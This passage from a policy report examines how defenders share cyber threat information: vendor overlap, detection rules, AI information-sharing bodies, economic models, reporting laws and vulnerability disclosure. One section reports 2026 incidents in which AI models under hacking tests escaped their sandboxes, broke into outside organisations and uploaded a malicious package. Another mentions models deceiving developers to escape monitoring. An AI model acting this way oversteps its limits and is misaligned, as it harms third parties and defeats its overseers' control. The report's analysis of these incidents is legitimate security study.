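Paying more does not obviously solve the problem. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared the indicators from two leading commercial vendors, whose services are too expensive for many organisations. For 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, an average of only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators for a group appeared in both vendors' lists. When both vendors listed an indicator, one was about a month behind the other on average.

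The low overlap has two possible explanations. If the vendors found indicators at random and independently, the share of one vendor's list that the other also held would estimate the share of all indicators that the other had found. Each vendor would then have known only a few per cent of what these groups were using. But the vendors have different customers in different countries, and a group may use different addresses against each vendor's customers. In that case, the vendors see more than the overlap suggests, and there is more to gain from combining their lists. Either way, a defender who subscribes to only one vendor misses many of the indicators. The month's delay is also much longer than the 200 hours that the attacker in the earlier model needed to get through ten thousand targets.

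The researchers also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid intelligence, and few were troubled by gaps in coverage. They valued reports that saved their analysts' time. That is reasonable, since a team that can look into twenty alarms a day and already has two hundred would gain little from a feed ten times as large. A team of AI agents might use all of it.

The COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition formed in the spring of 2020 to fight criminals who were exploiting the pandemic. It shared warnings for free, was open to volunteers, and attracted more than 4,000 members. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) tracked the coalition and found that most of what it published came from existing industry sources, and that many of the web domains members submitted never reached its blocklist. To keep out mistakes, the coalition checked each submission against VirusTotal, a service that collects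 the verdicts of dozens of security products. This kept false alarms low, but it also held back new discoveries, because a malicious domain that no product has flagged yet looks the same as a harmless one.

As a result, the blocklist drifted towards ordinary phishing, and only 1.4% to 3.6% of its domains were related to COVID-19. Existing abuse-detection systems had already detected 58.4% of all the domains on the list when they were listed, but only 25.1% of the pandemic-related ones. About three-quarters of the pandemic domains were therefore new to those systems, though these new domains made up at most 3% of the list. The coalition's members could find domains that the industry had missed, but its method of checking let few of them through. A shared defence that relies on reports from AI agents will need a way to confirm a threat that no one else has seen yet.

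### When the attacker changes the details

An attacker can replace an address or a file fingerprint almost as easily as defenders can share it, since changing one byte of a file gives it a new fingerprint. In 2013, the security analyst David Bianco ranked indicators by how much trouble losing them causes an attacker, in a diagram called the Pyramid of Pain. File fingerprints are at the bottom, followed by addresses and domains. The attacker's tools are near the top, and the attacker's habits and methods, which take the longest to relearn, are at the very top.

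AI makes the bottom of the pyramid even less useful. It can write a different program for each victim, in which case the fingerprint from one victim won't match the program used on the next. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to a US House subcommittee, described malware from the autumn of 2025 that used general-purpose AI models to write malicious functions during an attack.

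An attacker's method is harder to change than its address. In the invented attack on the hospitals, the attacker can use any address but always has to send the badly formed login request. A *detection rule*, a machine-readable description of what to look for in files or network traffic, can match that request, so it still works after the attacker has changed everything else. If the attacker's AI finds a new flaw for each hospital, the rule fails too. The hospitals can then share a more general pattern, such as an account that logs in from a new place and copies thousands of records within minutes, but this pattern may also match a doctor preparing an audit.

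In the earlier model, with a one-hour delay and 99% coverage, a rule that catches four out of five attempts on defenders who have installed it would leave about 2,120 victims. An indicator that the attacker never changes would leave 195, and one that the attacker changes every time would leave 9,800.

False alarms limit how general a rule can be. If a rule misfires once in every million events, a hospital whose network records 50 million events a day would get 50 false alarms daily, and ten thousand such hospitals would get half a million. Someone therefore has to test a rule on recordings of normal traffic from several organisations before others let it block anything. Meserole expects AI agents to produce detection rules quickly for newly discovered attack techniques. Testing those rules still requires records of ordinary activity, which hospitals and banks are reluctant to share.

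Defenders can also share *playbooks*, which are step-by-step responses to an attack that include which connection to cut, which passwords to reset, in what order, and what went wrong when somebody tried it. A playbook helps most when the recipient has no experts, or when an AI agent has to respond in seconds. Rules and playbooks are riskier to share than a list of old addresses, because an attacker who obtains a rule can have an AI rewrite the attack until the rule no longer catches it. Sharing a rule widely therefore increases coverage but may also shorten the rule's useful life.

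### Channels built for AI

In January 2025, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, the first official American guide to sharing news of attacks on AI systems. The Collaborative is a partnership between companies and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps civilian organisations defend their networks. The playbook grew out of two exercises in which government and industry rehearsed an AI security incident. It has checklists of what a company should report and explains how CISA would check the information and pass it on. Participation is voluntary.

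The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a permanent body, an AI-ISAC. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first ISAC for a technology instead of a sector. An AI company that saw criminals using its model to prepare attacks on banks could tell the AI-ISAC, and the government could then warn the banks. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said a draft memo was still going round government departments and there was no timetable. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he also wanted to avoid building something too similar to what private companies already had. The AI-ISAC does not appear to have launched by early December 2026.

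In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software flaws (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). In November a White House AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*, 2026). CISA, which has spent years building relationships with such companies, was not on the task force. Experts told Geller that its absence could make it harder to work with those companies (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026).

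IT-ISAC, the ISAC for the information technology industry, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that a new centre is unnecessary because AI is one of many tools attackers use, and nobody has created an ISAC for phishing. If the government has intelligence about AI-driven threats, it can already send it through existing channels. Each sector's ISAC also knows its members' systems and can adapt the advice to them. Existing ISACs are also experimenting with AI. The Center for Internet Security, which runs the ISAC for state and local governments, began a defence pilot with OpenAI in September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot* (2026).

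IT-ISAC has an interest in this conclusion, but it is probably right about attacks on ordinary networks. A bank that receives a malicious file needs the same kind of warning whether a person or a model wrote the file. The argument is weaker for evidence that only AI developers can see. For example, a developer may find that one customer has spent a week asking a model about the remote-access program that four hundred hospitals use. The hospitals' ISAC could make good use of that information, but the developer is not a member, so somebody has to be responsible for passing it on.

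AI developers can share warnings with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 the Forum announced in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances specific to the most advanced AI. The threats are attempts to break into or manipulate models. The vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model past its safeguards. The capabilities are those that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyber attacks.

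In February 2026 the Forum reported that its members had used the agreement to share jailbreak collections, security flaws and safety procedures. But the Forum's *Progress Update* does not report how many items they shared, how quickly, or what recipients changed as a result. The inspector general needed counts of indicators and participants to judge the government's programme, and outsiders have no such counts for judging the Forum's sharing. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced AI, but until it does, its warnings will not reach them.

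Meserole, the Forum's executive director, agrees with IT-ISAC that strengthening existing channels would be faster than creating new ones. Meserole also asked for clearer guidance on what competitors may tell each other under antitrust law, and said channels should favour useful information over volume, advice that the record of Automated Indicator Sharing supports. The Forum keeps its channel apart from legally required reports. Its slides for a government workshop in May 2026 distinguish continuous sharing among many parties from formal notices that a company sends to a regulator after an incident (Frontier Model Forum, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). In them, the Forum also warned against rules under which sharing would accidentally trigger a duty to report, since companies might then share less.

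### How news of the 2026 test incidents spread

A series of accidents in 2026 tested how quickly AI developers learn from each other's failures. Models from several companies broke into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic, Meta and Google had all used the same outside testing company, Irregular, whose test environment had an unintended internet connection. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes these cases from an earlier one at OpenAI, in which an AI agent reached the internet by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability.

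| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems. |
| April | The earliest of three further Claude incidents takes place. |
| May | Google's Gemini enters the systems of three companies. |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models broke out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic searches its own records and finds three incidents. |
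| July 27 | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations. |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes an account. |
| Late July | Irregular notifies the "relevant labs". |
| August 5 | Meta confirms an incident after a press report. |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident. |
| September 18 | Google confirms its three incidents after a press report. |

Nobody at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed the open connection for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two organisations it first managed to reach had not detected the intrusions either. Anthropic began looking because OpenAI had gone public, and it found the three incidents three days after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's disclosure contained no indicator that Anthropic could have loaded into a filter, because its models had got out by a different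 route. But the disclosure described the kind of failure, which prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 test runs for signs of internet access.

Anthropic could have warned Irregular sooner. It found the incidents on a Friday and notified Irregular on the Monday. It had already stopped its own hacking tests on the Thursday, but other customers' models could have been running in similar environments over the weekend. Irregular did not know about the fault until Anthropic found it. According to an Irregular spokesperson cited in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026), Irregular notified the other labs by the end of July, which would be at most four days after Anthropic notified it.

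Most of the public information about who warned whom involves Irregular. It supplied several competing labs, so it could tell each of them about the same fault without any of them having to approach a rival. Anthropic's July account describes how the company notified Irregular, the victims and the registry of Python software where one of its models had uploaded a malicious package. The account also describes a public appeal to other labs to search their own records, but does not mention a private warning to other developers. The Forum's channel is confidential, though, so a warning sent through it might not appear in any public record.

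The public learned of the incidents much later than the labs did. Meta confirmed its incident only after The Information had reported it. *Meta says AI model hacked into another company's systems during cybersecurity testing* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that Irregular called the fault the "exact same" one that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, and that Irregular said it was preparing a paper on how to run such tests safely. Google confirmed its incident 50 days after Anthropic's account, following a report in the Wall Street Journal. Google said it had contacted the organisations its model had entered, and Irregular said it had fixed all the known problems weeks earlier. So the delay may not have exposed anyone to this fault, but developers who were not Irregular's customers had to rely on what the companies chose to publish.

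A recipient of a warning also has to search the right records. Anthropic's first review relied on an AI agent to search its records and missed a set of test runs that had also had internet access. The company found these runs, which included the January incident, in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records of its models' activity. An automated filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, which found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The January intrusion went undiscovered for seven months, including several days or weeks after Anthropic had received the warning and acted on it.

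## Why defenders withhold information, and laws that change this

In the invented attack on four hundred hospitals, the first hospital's warning saves the other 399 almost $20 million but saves the first hospital nothing, because the intruder has already broken in there. That hospital also has several reasons to keep quiet.

Patients may go elsewhere if the news gets out. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, cite the online retailer Egghead.com, where a customer backlash after a break-in in 2000 contributed to its bankruptcy. Patients' lawyers could use the hospital's own account of what went wrong as evidence of negligence, and a regulator who reads it could open an investigation. A rival hospital could use it in its advertising. (Countries that report disease outbreaks run a similar risk, because others may respond with travel and trade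 bans.)

Even a confidential warning can leak. In January 2003 the security company Next Generation Software Services stopped working with CERT, the American government-sponsored centre for reporting flaws, because it believed CERT had passed its reports to potential competitors. Around the same time, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

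### Two models of sharing between firms

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, show that firms might withhold information even if none of these dangers existed. In their model, each of two firms chooses how much to spend on security, and a share θ of what it learns from that spending can reach the other firm at no extra cost. In the simplest version, a firm's protection depends on its own spending plus whatever reaches it from the other. Each firm tops this up to the amount x* that it would have spent alone, so the first firm spends

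x₁ = (x₁* − θ₂x₂*) / (1 − θ₁θ₂)

Two firms might each spend $100,000 on security without sharing information. If both share half of what they learn, each spends about $67,000 and receives the equivalent of $33,000 from the other, so both stay as safe as before.

In more general versions of the model, sharing can raise or lower security. In one example, each firm stands to lose 100 from a breach. When the firms share three-quarters of what they learn, each cuts its security spending from 9 to 4, and the chance of a breach still falls from 10% to 5%. In another example, a firm cuts its spending so much that a breach becomes slightly more likely. But as long as somebody enforces the sharing, each firm's total expected cost from breaches and spending falls.

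The trouble begins when the firms can choose how much to share. In the simplest version, the first firm spends:

| | The second firm shares half | The second firm shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The first firm shares half | $67,000 | $100,000 |
| The first firm shares nothing | $50,000 | $100,000 |

The first firm is equally safe in all four cases. If it stops sharing, the second firm has to spend the full $100,000 on its own security, and the first firm then gets half the benefit of a larger budget. Withholding never costs a firm anything, and it saves money whenever the other firm shares. Gordon and colleagues conclude that without added incentives, the only equilibrium is for nobody to share.

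One proposal would have the sharing body charge each member for the losses the other members actually suffer, and pay it a fixed subsidy equal to the losses those others would expect if everyone behaved ideally. Each member would then want whatever is best for the group. But the body would have to verify every loss and know how each member's spending affects its chance of a breach, and members are reluctant to reveal that kind of information.

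The model assumes that each firm knows how much the other will share before it sets its own budget, and that they make these decisions only once. But ISAC members deal with each other for years and can exclude a member that takes information without sharing any. The model also fits expertise that takes a lot of work to produce, such as a well-tested detection rule, better than it fits an address already in a hospital's logs.

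Gal-Or and Ghose assume that the two firms compete for customers. The firms choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, and then set their prices. A firm that shares may lose customers if news of its breaches leaks. But customers have more confidence in a firm when they know its competitor is helping it prevent breaches, so they buy more. If this second effect is strong enough, both firms share some information, though never all of it. When one firm then shares or spends more, the other has a reason to do more of both, as long as one firm's security spending does not draw too many customers away from the other. If cooperation makes customers less confident, the firms share nothing.

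In this model, firms share more when competition is fiercer. A firm that shares makes its rival's product more attractive, so the rival can charge more, and the firm can then raise its own price too. This benefit is largest when price competition is intense. Larger firms also share more, because they gain on more sales.

The two models differ mainly over whether customers reward sharing. Gal-Or and Ghose give the example of security software companies, whose customers include large corporations. Few patients choose a hospital because it belongs to an ISAC, and confidential warnings can't attract patients who don't hear about them. Hospitals are therefore probably closer to the model with free riding, while AI developers that sell to banks and governments may be closer to the one in which sharing attracts customers.

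### What American law protects

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, which is separate from the agency CISA) reduces the legal risks of sharing information about cyber threats. Companies can exchange this information with the government and each other without antitrust liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). The Act also protects them from lawsuits over the sharing and exempts what they share from public-records laws. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) adds that companies keep their legal privilege, such as the confidentiality of their lawyers' advice, and that the Act limits the government's use of the information to enforce regulations. Sharing is voluntary, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that companies have no duty to act on the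 warnings they receive.

These protections apply to the warning but not to the breach, so patients can still sue over stolen records. The Act also permits companies to run defensive measures, but WilmerHale points out that the Act's liability protection covers monitoring a network, not operating those measures. A hospital whose AI blocks a hostile address, and so cuts off an innocent clinic that uses the same address, could not rely on the Act if the clinic sued.

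The Act does not mention AI. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange intelligence about attacks. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he argues that the Act's existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. But he would like to add others, such as one for distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

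Congress wrote the Act to last ten years and let it expire at the end of September 2025. On November 12, Congress revived it until January 30, 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). It lapsed a second time at the end of January (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026), and a spending act later extended it to September 30, 2026. A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiry to December 11 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). In early December 2026, the Act is still in force but is due to expire in less than a week.

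The delay stems mostly from a dispute over government pressure on social media companies. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if it also limits that pressure. The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups asked Congress in November to adopt the House's extension. The groups argued that AI can now exploit flaws at machine speed, and that defenders need legal certainty to share information as quickly.

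This argument is strongest for automatic sharing. A bank that lets its AI send warnings without a lawyer's review has to know in advance that the law will protect those warnings. If the protection could end next week, the bank has a reason to keep the review, even though it delays warnings by hours.

### A council without its legal shield

Companies also lost a forum for discussing threats in March 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security cancelled the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, or CIPAC. The department had set up the council in 2006. It was the main place where government officials met the operators of power grids, hospitals and other essential services, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*.

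Its replacement, formed in the summer of 2026, is the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four kinds of council: for individual sectors, for threats that cross sectors, for industries that fit no single sector, and for regions. ANCHOR-CI has an initial term of two years.

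CIPAC was already exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a public transparency law, as a notice in the Federal Register (2023) shows, so ANCHOR-CI's exemption for important meetings is not the key difference that CyberScoop reported. The more important change is that ANCHOR-CI's charter leaves out CIPAC's liability protections. *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*, from Health-ISAC, the ISAC for health care, explains that these protections let executives discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, objected that the government must deal with the legal risks that stop companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

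The 2015 Act probably fills only part of this gap. It clearly covers sharing a hostile address or a detection rule, but a frank conversation about which hospitals have weak defences, and why, fits its definitions less easily.

### Legal risk or poor value?

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argued in June 2026 that antitrust barriers to sharing are a myth. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have held for more than two decades that legitimate exchanges of technical threat data do not break antitrust law. The Project thinks companies stay out of government-run sharing because it gives them little that is timely or useful. It cites Automated Indicator Sharing, the government programme that carries out the Act. Participation fell 65% from its 2020 peak, to 18 federal and 87 other participants in 2024. The number of indicators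 rose that year, but one private platform supplied 89% of the public collection.

The Act was in force throughout that decline, so legal protection was not enough to keep participants. ISACs had also been sharing warnings for sixteen years before the Act. Both facts support the Project's view, but the figures cover only the government's channel and don't show how much companies would share with each other without legal protection.

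The lapses offer a rough test of that. The Congressional Research Service warns that exchanges between companies, and even the market for cybersecurity services, may collapse without the Act. Neither seems to have collapsed during the first lapse, which lasted six weeks. Daniel told Roll Call a year later that there had not been "too much change" in sharing, although the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting. His impression is weak evidence about hospitals, since the companies in his alliance joined it to share. A bill in the Senate would also have made the protection retroactive, so a company could reasonably have kept sharing in the hope that it would pass. The lapses suggest that organisations already sharing can continue for a few weeks without the Act, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a cautious hospital would send its first warning.

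The antitrust risk is also more than a "myth". A policy statement describes how two agencies intend to act, but a competitor or customer can still sue. The Act's exemption, by contrast, gives a company a defence in court. Such a suit seems unlikely over a list of file fingerprints but more plausible over the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, under which competing AI developers also tell each other about advances in their models' capabilities. Gal-Or and Ghose's model gives another reason for care, because firms in it share information partly to soften price competition, which antitrust law exists to protect.

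The Project is probably right that poor value drives participants away, but free riding helps explain why the value is poor, since most members of the government's programme shared nothing. Legal protection reduces the risk of contributing but doesn't create an incentive to contribute.

### Laws that require reports

Governments can also make reporting compulsory. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) requires some companies to report attacks. The Congressional Research Service contrasts the occasional, one-way reports under CIRCIA with the continual sharing in all directions that the 2015 Act allows. Laws in Europe, China and two American states also impose reporting duties.

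| Law | Who reports what, and to whom | Deadline | Whether other defenders learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health report significant incidents to a national response team or authority. | 24 hours for an early warning, 72 hours for a fuller report, then a month for a final one | Authorities alert other affected countries and may inform the public. Organisations tell customers whose service is likely to suffer. |
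| EU Cyber Resilience Act (reporting since September 11, 2026) | Makers of software and connected devices report severe incidents, and flaws that attackers are already using, to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. | 24 hours, then 72 hours; a final report 14 days after a fix is available, or within a month for incidents | Response teams in other countries where the product is on sale normally receive the report. Makers inform affected users. |
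| US CIRCIA | Operators of essential services report substantial incidents and ransom payments to CISA. | 72 hours, or 24 hours for ransom payments | CISA must pass on anonymised indicators of continuing threats and publish quarterly summaries. |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced AI models report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if death or serious injury is imminent | The office publishes an anonymised annual summary from 2027. |
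| New York's RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Large developers of such models report critical safety incidents to an office in the Department of Financial Services. | 72 hours | The office publishes an annual report. |
| China's 2021 vulnerability rules | Makers of network products report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. | 48 hours | The ministry shares reports with other state bodies. The rules restrict publication before a fix exists. |

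CIRCIA's duties begin only once CISA has issued a final rule, which was due in October 2025. CISA missed that date.

Most of these deadlines are too long to help stop an attack in progress. The attacker in the earlier model reaches 1,200 of the 10,000 targets in 24 hours, 3,600 in 72 hours, and all of them almost a week before California's 15-day limit. CIRCIA's purpose, according to the Congressional Research Service, is to understand past incidents in order to prevent later ones. An annual summary can help with that, but a hospital cannot use it to block an attack that is under way.

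The two state laws also cover fewer incidents than their names suggest. In California, loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The break-ins during the 2026 hacking tests would probably not have qualified.

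Laws that require sharing remove the choice at the centre of Gordon and colleagues' model, in which firms gain when somebody enforces sharing. But the firms still spend too little on security, because each ignores how its spending benefits the other. Reporting laws may make this underspending worse, because the deadline usually starts when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that does not look for intruders has little to report. To make reporting less risky, lawmakers have also given legal protection to companies that report. Under NIS2, notifying cannot by itself increase a company's liability, and CIRCIA bars lawsuits based on the report itself.

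Congress could require security firms and cloud providers to share the threat information they collect from many customers, an option the Congressional Research Service lists. The duty would fall on a few companies that already look for intruders across thousands of networks and are more likely than a small clinic to have the staff to write a useful warning.

China's rules create a different danger, because the ministry learns of flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported in 2023 that the ministry's system shares reports with bodies including part of the Ministry of State Security, which hacks foreign targets. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to a rise in the use of zero-days by attackers based in China. This evidence is circumstantial, since these attackers also find flaws themselves. The rules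 do affect how companies behave. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business told the maintainers of Log4j, a free program that millions of computers use to keep records, about a severe flaw in it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company because it had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry too.

In 2023, security experts raised a similar concern about the European Cyber Resilience Act, warning that a collection of unpatched flaws in government hands would attract spies and thieves. The European duty is narrower than the Chinese one. It covers only flaws that somebody is already exploiting, so a report is less likely to give a government a weapon that no attacker has. In exceptional cases, a national response team can also delay sharing a report with its counterparts in other countries if sharing it more widely would be dangerous.

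## Reporting flaws to the people who can fix them

Lasting protection for the four hundred hospitals depends on the maintainer of the remote-access program fixing the flaw, so whoever finds it has to tell the maintainer without telling attackers. Most security researchers do this through *coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (CVD), which means telling the maintainer first and the public after an agreed time. An *embargo* is the period when everyone involved keeps the flaw secret while the maintainer prepares a patch.

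### The bargain and its deadline

Filippo Valsorda used to lead the security team for Google's Go programming language. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he describes coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) as a trade. The finder reports a flaw that the maintainer missed and keeps quiet about it, so that the maintainer can release a fix before attackers have an exploit. In return, the maintainer answers quickly, investigates, keeps the finder informed and gives the finder public credit.

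In the early days, companies often answered well-meaning researchers with legal threats. In the 1990s, supporters of *full disclosure* made flaws public, arguing that software makers ignored private reports and acted only when embarrassed. Opponents objected that this handed the flaws to criminals. Valsorda credits the full-disclosure movement with convincing the industry that legal threats were counterproductive.

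The compromise was to set a deadline after which the flaw would be made public. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a reporting centre, adopted a default limit of 45 days in 2000. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, set a limit of 90 days when it began in 2014, and that became the usual limit. With a deadline, maintainers know when the public will find out if they do nothing, and finders who have promised to wait 90 days can't publish whenever they like. The people who run the software have no say in the deadline, although they suffer if it is badly chosen.

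Embargoes are harder to keep when many companies' products share a flaw. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found one in the domain name system, which computers use to look up the numerical address of a website. If one company had released its fix early, attackers could have studied it and attacked the other companies' customers. Katie Moussouris, then at Microsoft, helped Kaminsky gather the people who had to act together. Moussouris (2026) recalls in *PHP2Shell* that the patches fixed the flaw without pointing straight to it, and that Kaminsky begged other researchers not to speculate in public. A security company accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out.

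### How one embargo went in 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs many of the world's websites. In October 2026 its maintainers fixed two related flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a web server. The dates below come mainly from Moussouris and from The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

| Date | What happened |
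|---|---|
| 2024 | A PHP developer notices the first signs of the problem while fixing something else. |
| July 30, 2026 | The security firm Calif begins an audit of PHP under an OpenAI programme. |
| August 11 | Calif and OpenAI independently report the same underlying fault. |
| August 24 | Wiz, another security company, reports further ways to attack it. |
| September 18 | OpenAI reports more. |
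| October 17 | Amazon records an attempted attack. |
| October 20 | The flaws' catalogue numbers leak. PHP brings its release forward by a day, and half an hour later Calif posts a demonstration video by mistake. |
| October 21, morning | Chainguard, which distributes ready-made software packages, ships the fix more than six hours early. |
| October 21 | PHP releases the patches. |

No deadline applied in 2024, because no outsider had reported anything. PHP's security team drafted several fixes, but each risked breaking existing websites, opening a new weakness or requiring changes to many add-ons by other developers. The team made decisions by consensus, nobody knew of a practical attack, and work stalled for months. The Foundation calls the delay a "structural failure", and the team is moving to majority decisions. After the August reports, the fix became the top priority for the Foundation's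 security staff, but it still took 71 days, even though they eventually worked through weekends.

Chainguard had received the patch under embargo to prepare its packages. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said he released it early because attackers were already exploiting the flaw. The Foundation called this a unilateral breach and said its team had found no working public exploit. According to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches, which gives Lorenc's claim some support. But an early release by one distributor protects only its own customers, while attackers can study the fix to learn how to attack everyone else.

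Two days after the release, someone made another serious PHP flaw public, and PHP was still preparing the patch on the morning of November 19, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026). Later that day, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported fixes for seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete.

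### Project Glasswing and the backlog of reports

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their software for flaws. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and whose maintainers are often volunteers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives results up to late May. The model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in the open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic's staff, had checked 1,752 of those. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

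By November the numbers were much larger, as Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) records:

| Stage, up to November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models produced candidates | 37,966 |
| Outside firms checked | 6,376 |
| Outside firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received after that check | 1,862 |
| Maintainers received directly, without it | 3,225 |
| Maintainers received in total, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
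| Maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Maintainers patched | 629 |

Most candidate flaws never reach a maintainer. The firms have checked about one in six, and Anthropic says a lack of capacity has kept it from reporting many of the flaws they confirmed. Maintainers have patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why so few flaws had been patched. Most reports were still early in their 90-day window, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and the people who fix flaws were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day window now explains much less, because by November some serious flaws were past the deadline and still secret. Some patches probably still go uncounted because maintainers don't announce them. Overload looks like the main cause. Between late August and early November, Anthropic's count of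 patched flaws rose from 421 to 629, or about three a day. At that rate, maintainers would need four years to fix the other 4,458 reported flaws, although they will reject some and may speed up.

Organisations can fix flaws faster when they own the code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Other companies used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes that pace largely to the companies fixing their own code. They did not have to find a volunteer, convince them the report was genuine and agree on a date. Much of the delay in fixing open-source code therefore seems to come from coordination.

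Garrity (2026), who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, compared Anthropic's claims with its ledger of findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. These flaws may not be typical, but the checks in May also found that Claude overrated many flaws. If nine in ten reports are rated high or critical, the rating hardly helps a volunteer decide what to fix first.

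Garrity also found that the ledger marked only 202 flaws as fixed when Anthropic's headline total was 421, and that it listed more withdrawn findings than fixed ones. Garrity took this as a reason to doubt that over 90% of the checked findings were real. This is weak evidence, because Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that a withdrawal can mean a known flaw or an edited entry. But the same page reports that Anthropic lowered several totals in November after discovering that many of its reported findings duplicated others, so some maintainers had probably received two reports of the same flaw from Anthropic.

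The security writer Bruce Schneier was harsher in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026). He called it weird that maintainers had patched almost nothing, suspected "something fishy about the data", and criticised Anthropic for asking the public to trust it. The ledger partly addresses the problem of trust by including a *hash* for each finding, a digital fingerprint of the details that lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not changed them. Until Anthropic publishes the details, though, outsiders cannot tell from the hash whether a flaw matters.

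### When others can find the same flaw

An embargo works only if other people are unlikely to discover the flaw before the patch is ready. AI makes early discovery more likely, because an agent can find a flaw from a small hint and researchers with similar tools find the same flaws independently.

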